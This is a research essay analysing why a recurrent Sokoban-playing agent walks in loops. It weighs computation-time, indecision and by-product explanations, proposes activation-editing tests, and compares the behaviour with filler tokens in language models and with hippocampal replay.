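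Researchers could test whether the agent needs the time it spends pacing by cutting out the loop. At the point where the loop begins, they would make the agent take the move it originally took after the loop, then let it continue by itself. If it played the same solution as often as before, the time spent looping was unnecessary. If it failed more levels or went back to pacing, the time probably mattered. This test wouldn't require access to the agent's activations.

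The 82% figure also has a selection problem. The researchers chose each of these moments because a cycle began there, so without the replacement the rate of cycling would have been 100%. Anything that disturbed the network's memory might have lowered that rate, especially where two moves were almost equally strong. The post's claim that the result "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan" is too strong without a control that disturbs the memory but adds no time, such as a small random change to the activations.

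After the wait, a new cycle began on the very next step in 13.26% of cases and later within the N moves in another 4.35%, so about three quarters of the new cycles began immediately. If they were accidents, they should have been spread more evenly, with about a quarter starting on the first move after a four-step wait. In roughly one case in eight, then, waiting seems to have left the cause of the cycle in place. The plan may still have been unsettled, or the agent may already have made the level unsolvable.

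### A cheaper way to wait

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues added a NOOP, an action that does nothing, and trained new networks on the modified game. The penalty for an ordinary move stayed at 0.1 points, while the penalty for a NOOP was between 0.05 and 0.1. A NOOP leaves the game in the same state, so it counts as a one-step cycle. When the NOOP penalty was smaller, NOOPs made up a larger share of the steps in cycles, but the total number of steps in cycles stayed about the same.

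This counts against explanations in which the walking itself is important. For example, if most loops were abandoned trips to a box, a NOOP would be a poor substitute, because it takes the agent nowhere. But the result doesn't show why the network waits, since any of the three accounts can explain the switch:

- On the computation account, a NOOP buys the same processing time for less.
- On the indecision account, training could teach an undecided agent to stand still instead of walking back and forth.
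- On the by-product account, even steps with no purpose should shift towards the cheapest action.

The total may have stayed steady because the NOOP reduced the loss from delay too little to change how long the networks waited, so it is weak evidence that the network needs a fixed amount of time. Most of the loss comes from the discount on future reward. Suppose the agent can solve a level in 30 moves, placing boxes on moves 8, 15, 22 and 30. At the start, its future reward is worth about 4.3 points after discounting. A six-step delay reduces this by 17%, or about 0.72 points, and adds 0.56 points in step penalties. Even the NOOP with the smallest penalty only halves the step penalties, which lowers the total loss by about a fifth, from 1.28 points to 1.00.

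These networks would be useful for studying the plan itself. When the agent chooses a NOOP, the picture of the board stays the same, as in a thinking step, but the agent has chosen to wait. Because the agent isn't moving, any change in the agent-path channels must come from the network's continuing computation.

### Two paths to one box

On the hand-drawn level with two equally good paths, the agent normally goes right for three steps, comes back and then goes left. Taufeeque and colleagues used the Agent-Directions probe to write one of the two paths into the activations on the first step only. The agent then followed whichever path they had written in, going left immediately or going right without turning back.

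The edit gave the network no extra ticks, so extra time can't explain the result. On this level, the state of the plan at the first move seems to have caused the detour, which counts against the by-product account. But this is only one level, and the researchers describe no control edit to test whether a random disturbance would have had the same effect.

One edit was enough here, whereas the roundabout route that the researchers imposed on a nearly empty level disappeared once they stopped editing. They describe the plans in these levels as "bistable and unstable". A small push can decide between two equally good paths, and the chosen path then persists, but the network replaces an imposed path that is clearly worse.

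This result fits both the computation account and the indecision account. The edit gave the network a complete path, which is what it lacks under the computation account. The edit also favored one path over the other, which would settle the choice for an undecided network.

Researchers could separate these effects with two edits on the same level. The first would write in only the first square or two of the path on the left, giving it a lead without completing it. The second would write in both complete paths at equal strength. If only the first edit removed the detour, the network had lacked a decision. If only the second did, that would suggest the network had lacked a complete path.

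A simple tie doesn't fully explain the detour either. The paths were equally good at the start, but if the three steps to the right followed the path on that side, that path was three squares shorter and the left path three squares longer by the time the agent turned round. The left path may have connected to the box first and become stronger despite its length. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent-path channels for each direction inhibit the next-action channels for the others. This can exaggerate a small lead in the network's output, so an agent with two nearly equal plans still makes a definite move.

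In both accounts, an unsettled plan causes the pacing and settling the plan ends it. They differ over what the time spent pacing achieves. Both could be right if indecision makes the agent walk in circles and training preserved this behavior because the delay often prevents a bad push. On the two-path level, the delay gains nothing, and choosing either path at once would have saved six steps. Pacing could still be worthwhile on average, depending on what happens on other levels.

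### Bad plans that settle too soon

A plan can be bad without being unsettled, and the agent often fails to wait when its plan is bad. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that DRC(3,3) solves with six thinking steps but not without them. Without the thinking steps, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than it does on an average level. With them, it takes longer to place the first three boxes but solves the level.

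On about 3,400 of the 50,000 levels in the medium set, the agent failed but would have succeeded if it had taken more time. It has the same problem on the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues drew.

This suggests that a bad plan alone isn't enough to cause pacing. A short-sighted plan may connect a box to a target quickly, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then strengthens it. The plan can look as settled in the path channels as a good one, so the agent would have no internal signal to wait before making a fatal push.

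This fits a version of the computation account in which unfinished or disputed plans cause pacing. It fits less well with the stronger claim that the network "seeks test-time compute when needed", because on thousands of levels the agent needs more time and doesn't take it. Training may have favoured this compromise, because waiting longer before every push would let the agent solve some more levels but reduce its reward on all the levels it already solves.

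### Pacing after a level is lost

Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the agent cycles until the time limit on a level it has made unsolvable. This is what we would expect if an unsettled plan causes pacing, since the network can't complete a plan for every box on such a level.

Any agent that stops pushing boxes will eventually cycle. If it can reach 20 squares, it must revisit one within 20 moves, and because no box has moved, the game is then back in an earlier state. The cycles therefore show only that the agent has stopped pushing, which it might do for many reasons.

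Training has little effect on this behaviour because, once no more reward is available, every move loses the agent the same 0.1 points. The cycles show that not all pacing helps the network solve the level. A supporter of the computation account could reply that pacing is useful on solvable levels and continues out of habit on lost ones. If so, studies of what triggers pacing should include the lost levels.

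An agent that directly controls its processing time shows a related pattern. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a network that plays Boxoban and chooses how many times to repeat its internal computation before each move, up to 16. The paper defines difficulty as the number of pushes left in the quickest solution. In episodes the agent solved, the average rose from 6 repetitions with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. In episodes it failed, the number of repetitions had no meaningful relation to difficulty. Since an unsolvable position has no quickest solution, the measurements from failed episodes must come from positions that could still be solved. Extra processing can therefore lose its connection to difficulty even before the agent makes a fatal mistake.

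### Can pacing be deliberate?

The probe for detecting cycles, called the Pacing probe, had an F1 score of 31.0%, against 12.8% for a rule that always answers "yes". The second figure shows how common cycles were in the data. A rule that always answers "yes" finds every cycle step, so its recall is 100%, and its precision is the share $p$ of steps in cycles. This gives

$$\frac{2p}{1+p} = 0.128, \qquad p \approx 0.068.$$

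About 7% of the steps were therefore in cycles. The activations contain some information about whether the agent is in a cycle, although Taufeeque and colleagues treat the probe's result as a failure. If the probe's precision and recall are both 31%, then in a sample of 1,000 steps with 68 in cycles, it would mark 68 steps, 21 of them correctly. Marking 68 steps at random would get about five right. The probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany cycles, such as an unfinished plan, rather than the cycles themselves.

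The test also has two weaknesses. The probe's training data, like the box probe's, came from hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode. Also, whether a step belongs to a cycle depends on whether the agent later returns. If it returns only by chance, nothing in the network could have marked the first step as part of a cycle. A network could therefore represent pacing well while it is under way and still score poorly at the start of each loop.

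The 7% figure is also surprisingly low if the agent usually paces until the time limit on levels it fails. DRC(3,3) fails 57% of hard levels, and a failed episode lasts 120 steps. If solved episodes last about 40 steps, failed episodes would average only about ten cycle steps each, even if every cycle step occurred in a failed episode. Either long stretches of cycling are less common than the description suggests, or the researchers left many of them out of the data.

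Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing "deliberate" mainly to distinguish it from accidental cycling, and they support this by showing that extra time removes most cycles. A cycle is deliberate in this sense if waiting can replace it. The network doesn't have to represent its own pacing for this to be true, but it could still be undecided, since waiting could settle a choice between two plans.

A more demanding meaning is that pacing depends on the state of the plan. The agent would walk in circles while its plan was unfinished, stop when the plan was complete, and start again if someone removed part of it. The agent still wouldn't need to represent pacing, because weak activation in the path channels could be enough to hold back a push. The edit on the two-path level gives some evidence for this kind of control.

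The most demanding meaning is that the network represents the option of gaining time and chooses it for that reason. The poor result of the Pacing probe is weak evidence against this. The computation account requires at most something like the second meaning.

### Interventions that could settle the cause

No published study of DRC(3,3) appears to have changed the plan only during the agent's own pacing and then measured whether the pacing continued. Writing a finished plan into the box-path channels at the start of a loop, as described earlier, would be one such test. Two others would change the plan during the loop or at its end:

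| Test | Computation account | Indecision account | By-product account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the box plan during a loop | Pacing lasts longer | Pacing ends sooner if rival box plans were alternating | No effect on pacing |
| Restore the old plan at the end | Pacing resumes, or the agent fails more levels | Pacing may resume, but failures hardly increase | No effect on pacing |

Researchers would freeze the box plan by resetting the box-path channels to their starting values after every tick of the loop, while letting the agent-path and next-action channels change as usual. If the plan needed repair, the network couldn't repair it. If the network were alternating between two box plans, freezing them would keep the same one stronger, and the agent should stop turning round. This is the best of the three tests for separating computation from indecision. As a control, researchers would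 freeze an equal number of channels that don't hold the plan.

The between-step ablation by Taufeeque and colleagues is the closest existing experiment, but it emptied the path channels throughout whole episodes and measured how many levels the agent solved. It would be easy to count the cycles in those runs as well. If pacing depends on an unfinished plan, an agent that keeps losing its plan should pace more.

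Researchers could take a finished plan from the loop itself. The board is identical at the start and end of the loop, so they could run the episode once, save the path channels at the end of the loop, and copy them into the network at the start of a second run. This would require neither a probe nor an invented plan. They should first copy only the 20 box-movement channels, because copying the agent-movement channels could end the loop just by directing the agent's steps. Copying the 37 channels outside the plan would again serve as a control.

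The earlier edits on the two-path level, on the corridor levels and in the starting memory show that a DRC(3,3) can use a plan it didn't build. None of these experiments tested whether a finished box plan shortens the loops on ordinary levels.

Restoring the old plan would require copying in the other direction, from the start of the loop to the end. But the network recomputes its plan at every tick, so if researchers restore only the box-movement channels to their old values, the other path channels could rebuild the new plan almost immediately. Researchers would first have to check that the restored plan lasts for at least one move. If it doesn't, unchanged behaviour would not be evidence about the cause of pacing.

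Two existing interventions could test more specific causes. Removing the connections between the box-down and box-right channels keeps two rival routes active. If the indecision account is right, the agent should then pace for longer on levels with two good routes. Making the negative values at a wall positive blocks backtracking, which should prolong loops where the network has to abandon a failed route if the computation account is right. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effects of both interventions on the plan, but not on pacing.

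Researchers could also compare copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The winner-takes-all connections had formed by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, and continued to strengthen afterwards. If pacing is mainly a failure to choose between plans, it should become less common as these connections strengthen. If training rewards pacing because it gives the network time to repair plans, pacing should persist or become more common, at least on levels that are still difficult for it. Many other things change during training, so this comparison would be weaker evidence than an intervention, but it would only require counting cycles.

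## Do other systems that pause show the same kind of internal change?

Waiting improves the readable plan in every DRC network where researchers have tested it, including one with a single layer and one that runs its layers only once per move. They know much less about pauses that a network makes on its own. In these studies, they counted loops only in DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1), and they did not report what happened to DRC(1,1)'s plan during its loops. Language models and people also do something useful during a pause, but their pauses differ from pacing in ways that limit the comparison.

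### Close relatives of DRC(3,3)

Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues repeated parts of their work on other networks:

| Network | Readable plan during thinking steps | Extra medium levels solved | Study of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Improves | 5.8 points (six steps) | Researchers counted loops but did not report the plan inside them |
| DRC(9,1) | Improves | 5.3 points (five steps) | None |
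| DRC(1,9) | Improves | 0.8 points (five steps) | None |
| DRC(3,3), four more training runs | No measurement | No measurement | None |
| DRC(3,3) trained on Mini PacMan | No measurement | Not applicable | None |
| ResNet | Cannot take thinking steps | Not applicable | None; researchers rule pacing out by argument |

DRC(1,1) has one layer and runs it once per move. The box probe reads its plan with an F1 score of 72.3%, compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3), and does worst on pushes far in the future. A caption in the same paper gives a score of about 60%, which may come from the thinking steps at the start of an episode, when the plan is still forming. During thinking steps, the planned paths get longer and the F1 score rises. The network also plays less hastily, placing its first three boxes later and its fourth earlier.

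Six thinking steps raise DRC(1,1)'s solve rate on medium levels by 5.8 points and DRC(3,3)'s by 4.7, but DRC(1,1) fails far more levels without them. Based on the solve rates that Taufeeque and colleagues give in the path-channel paper, waiting removes a net 8% of DRC(1,1)'s failures on medium levels and 2% on hard ones, compared with 20% and 12% for DRC(3,3). This difference makes sense if the benefit depends on the amount of computation, because six thinking steps add six layers of computation for DRC(1,1) and 54 for DRC(3,3).

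The levels that DRC(3,3) solves only after more waiting have longer solutions than the others, but this isn't true for DRC(1,1). So waiting probably helps the smaller network finish or correct short plans. Long repairs would take it too many moves. The earlier backtracking example took DRC(3,3) 12 ticks, or 36 layers of computation. If DRC(1,1) needed as many layers, it would take 36 moves, and discounting would reduce the value of all later reward to about a third (0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.33).

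Like DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) paces mostly at the start of levels, and waiting removes most of those loops. Reading DRC(1,1)'s plan during the loops would be a good check on the DRC(3,3) result. DRC(1,1) does a ninth as much computation per move, so if its F1 score rose just as fast per move during loops, computation would be a poor explanation for the rise, and an error in how the probe reads early activations would become more likely.

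### Nine layers or nine ticks

Bush and colleagues trained two networks that each apply nine layers in sequence per move. DRC(9,1) passes its information once through nine different layers, so it has no extra ticks between moves. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times. After 100 million training steps each, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of new unfiltered levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%.

Five thinking steps give either network 45 more layers of computation, and the probes' F1 scores rise in both. But DRC(9,1) solves 5.3 percentage points more of the medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solves only 0.8 points more. So a plan can match the agent's later moves more closely without helping it solve many more levels. This calls for caution about the pacing results, where a rising F1 score is the main evidence that the plan gets better. DRC(1,9) may have too little capacity to turn a more definite plan into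 a better one.

Bush and colleagues also used their probes' weights to edit both networks' plans and steer the agent along longer routes. In DRC(9,1), edits to the box plan worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. The researchers suggest that the network represents its box plan in several layers but can change it effectively in only one. If so, a probe could detect an improvement in a layer where the plan has little influence on the next push. The single-layer F1 scores for this network are therefore weaker evidence about behaviour than they appear.

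In the examples that Bush and colleagues drew, DRC(9,1) takes more moves to arrive at a plan than DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3). If the computation account is right, it should also wait more. The researchers could check this easily because their version of Sokoban lets an agent that needs time stand still instead of walking in a circle, and the step penalty is only 0.01 points. Their appendices don't report how often any of the agents stood still.

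### More training runs of the same network

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four extra DRC(3,3) networks. These networks also have kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards. Three of them have five long-term channels each, and the fourth has two.

The evidence for the winner-takes-all mechanism is a little less uniform. The caption to the published weights attributes it to all the networks, but the accompanying text attributes it only to "most" of them. Any exception would be worth finding because, if the indecision account is right, a network with weaker inhibition should pace more. The researchers compared the networks' weights but did not count their loops.

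There is separate evidence that pacing recurs across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained three networks for each penalty in the NOOP experiment, and these also spent steps in cycles. The researchers counted the cycles but did not read the networks' plans, so the mechanism behind them is unknown. There is no cycle count for the other extra networks, whose mechanism is known.

### A network that carries nothing forward

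The ResNet starts afresh at every move, so it is a control for improvement that comes only from time passing. Its labels change over an episode in the same way as DRC(3,3)'s, but its plan doesn't improve.

Within a single move, however, the ResNet's plan does improve, as probes on its separate layers become more accurate through the early and middle layers. Bush and colleagues found the same in their own 24-block ResNet. Its box plan improved until about the tenth block and its plan for the agent's walk until about the sixteenth, after which the probes did worse. In one example, the first block's plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a later block's plan sent one of them elsewhere. DRC(3,3) makes the same kind of revision over several ticks, and here it happened before the agent's first move.

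Together these results suggest that plans improve with more layers of computation, and that additional moves matter only if a network can carry its computation from one move to the next.

The ResNet is an imperfect control because it has no memory that needs a few steps to settle, so it can't show whether the DRC(3,3) probe misreads early activations. A closer control would use a second copy of DRC(3,3). While the original agent chose all the moves, researchers could show each board to the copy with its memory empty, run it for three ticks, and read its plan with a probe trained on whole episodes. The difference between the agent's plan and the copy's would be the contribution of earlier computation, which researchers could measure separately for steps inside and outside loops.

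The ResNet can't gain computing time by pacing, but it can still walk in a circle by accident if it picks its moves partly at random. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report how often this happens. That number would help evaluate the by-product account, since it would give a rough rate of looping in a network that gains nothing from waiting.

### The same network in another game

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. A probe for the agent's route over the whole episode, like the one they used in Sokoban, found little. Probes limited to the next 16 moves did better. In the examples, connected paths appear and develop from move to move, but the network often replaces large parts of them. The paths tend to lead to a nearby pill or an edible ghost.

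The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they did not test edits to the plan or look for pauses. Pauses would be hard to study in Mini PacMan because the ghosts keep moving. A plan could change during a pause simply because the old route had become dangerous, whereas a Sokoban board stays the same. Pausing could also end the episode in Mini PacMan, while in Sokoban it loses the agent 0.1 points.

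### Filler tokens in language models

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can put meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and the model's answer. This resembles a thinking step because the model gets more processing but no new information, and it can't write out any reasoning.

In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler nearly doubled accuracy on systems of equations, from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. On a task that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler before the question had no benefit. This is expected because a token can draw only on tokens that precede it, so those dots can't contribute computation about a problem the model hasn't yet read. Like the ResNet, this placement test separates useful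 computation from mere delay.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines the activations in Qwen3-235B, a model with 94 layers, during two kinds of filler, animal names and Fibonacci numbers. The researchers copied activations from the animal tokens into a run that used the numbers, a method called activation patching. Copying at layers 0 to 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in performance between the two fillers. Copying at layer 70 or above made performance worse.

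This intervention shows that the filler's activations affect the answer, but it tells us less about what they contain. Recovery at the lowest layers is almost guaranteed, because replacing the activations there is nearly the same as replacing the words themselves. It is more interesting that the copied activations no longer help in the upper layers, possibly because the model has by then moved what it needs from the filler to the place where it produces the answer.

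The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the filler's activations at each layer, and they conclude that the benefit starts in the early layers. But each probe's input is an average over all the filler tokens, so the probes can show at which layer the answer becomes readable, but not whether it becomes more readable from one token to the next, as a plan might improve during a loop. Their best evidence about timing comes from a behavioural test that used 50 filler tokens of one kind followed by 50 of the other. The result depended on which kind came first, and they infer that the early positions matter more than the later ones.

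The two cases would differ even with a probe at every token. In a language model like Qwen3-235B, each layer works only from the layers below it, at the same token or earlier ones. A hundred fixed filler tokens therefore let the model compute more in parallel, but the longest chain of computation leading to its next token still has 94 layers. Six moves of pacing lengthen the chain in DRC(3,3), adding 54 layers after the first move. DRC(3,3) also overwrites its memory as it runs, so a failed path can disappear from it, whereas a language model keeps the activations of earlier tokens unchanged and a correction can appear only at a later token. Evidence that filler tokens help therefore does not show that a network has repaired a plan.

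### Imagined routes in an agent and in people

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a navigation agent that can choose to spend time planning. It plans by sampling an imagined series of actions, called a rollout, from its own policy (the rule by which it chooses moves). The agent learned on its own to plan when planning was beneficial.

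A rollout is easy to read because it is already a series of actions, so no probe has to reconstruct it from activations. But the researchers gave the agent its means of planning, so it is poor evidence for what a network that wasn't given one does while walking in a circle. It supports a more limited point in the computation account, that training can teach a recurrent network when thinking is worth the time it takes. The nearest equivalent in Sokoban is the DRC(3,3) with a NOOP action, though a NOOP only gives the network time and doesn't determine how the network uses it.

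*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of replay in people. Replay is a pattern of brain activity that follows the order of earlier experiences, such as places along a route. Before a choice, rapid replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning was more beneficial. After participants had learned the result of their choice, when no further action was imminent, replay instead favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past. The researchers interpret this as a way of preserving memories.

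Both results are correlations between replay and the situation, so they do not establish that replay improved the next choice. They do show why finding a path in a system's activity during a pause is not enough to determine what the activity does. It might help choose the next action or keep old information available, and the researchers could distinguish these only by comparing pauses before a choice with pauses after one.

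The same ambiguity exists in DRC(3,3), which has to recompute its plan at every tick to keep it, so strong activity in the path channels during a loop could be upkeep of a finished plan. Sokoban allows a comparison similar to the one in people. Some loops come before the first push, when a decision is still ahead, and others come after a mistake has made the level unsolvable. If pacing helps with the next decision, lasting changes to the next box's route should be common in the early loops and rare in the late ones. If they are equally common in both, the changes are more likely to be something the network does all the time.

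### What carries over to Sokoban

The other systems make it more plausible that a loop can help DRC(3,3). Extra processing affects networks of several designs, provided the problem is already in view and the system can use the results later. These systems offer less evidence about why the agent paces, because experimenters imposed most of the pauses, and the one artificial agent here that clearly chose to plan had planning built in as an option.

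Exchanging activations between two kinds of pause would transfer well to DRC(3,3). On the same Sokoban level, researchers could let one copy of the network walk its loop and give another copy the same number of thinking steps. Both copies would then have identical boards and the same number of ticks. On levels where the two copies then play differently, researchers could replace the second copy's box-path channels with the first's and see which copy's solution it plays.

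If the second copy switched to the first one's solution, the box plan would explain the difference between walking and waiting. If it switched only when the researchers also copied the agent-path channels, the walk itself would have changed the plan for the agent's movements. Thinking steps would then be a weaker substitute for pacing, since they would give the network the same time but leave it with a different plan.
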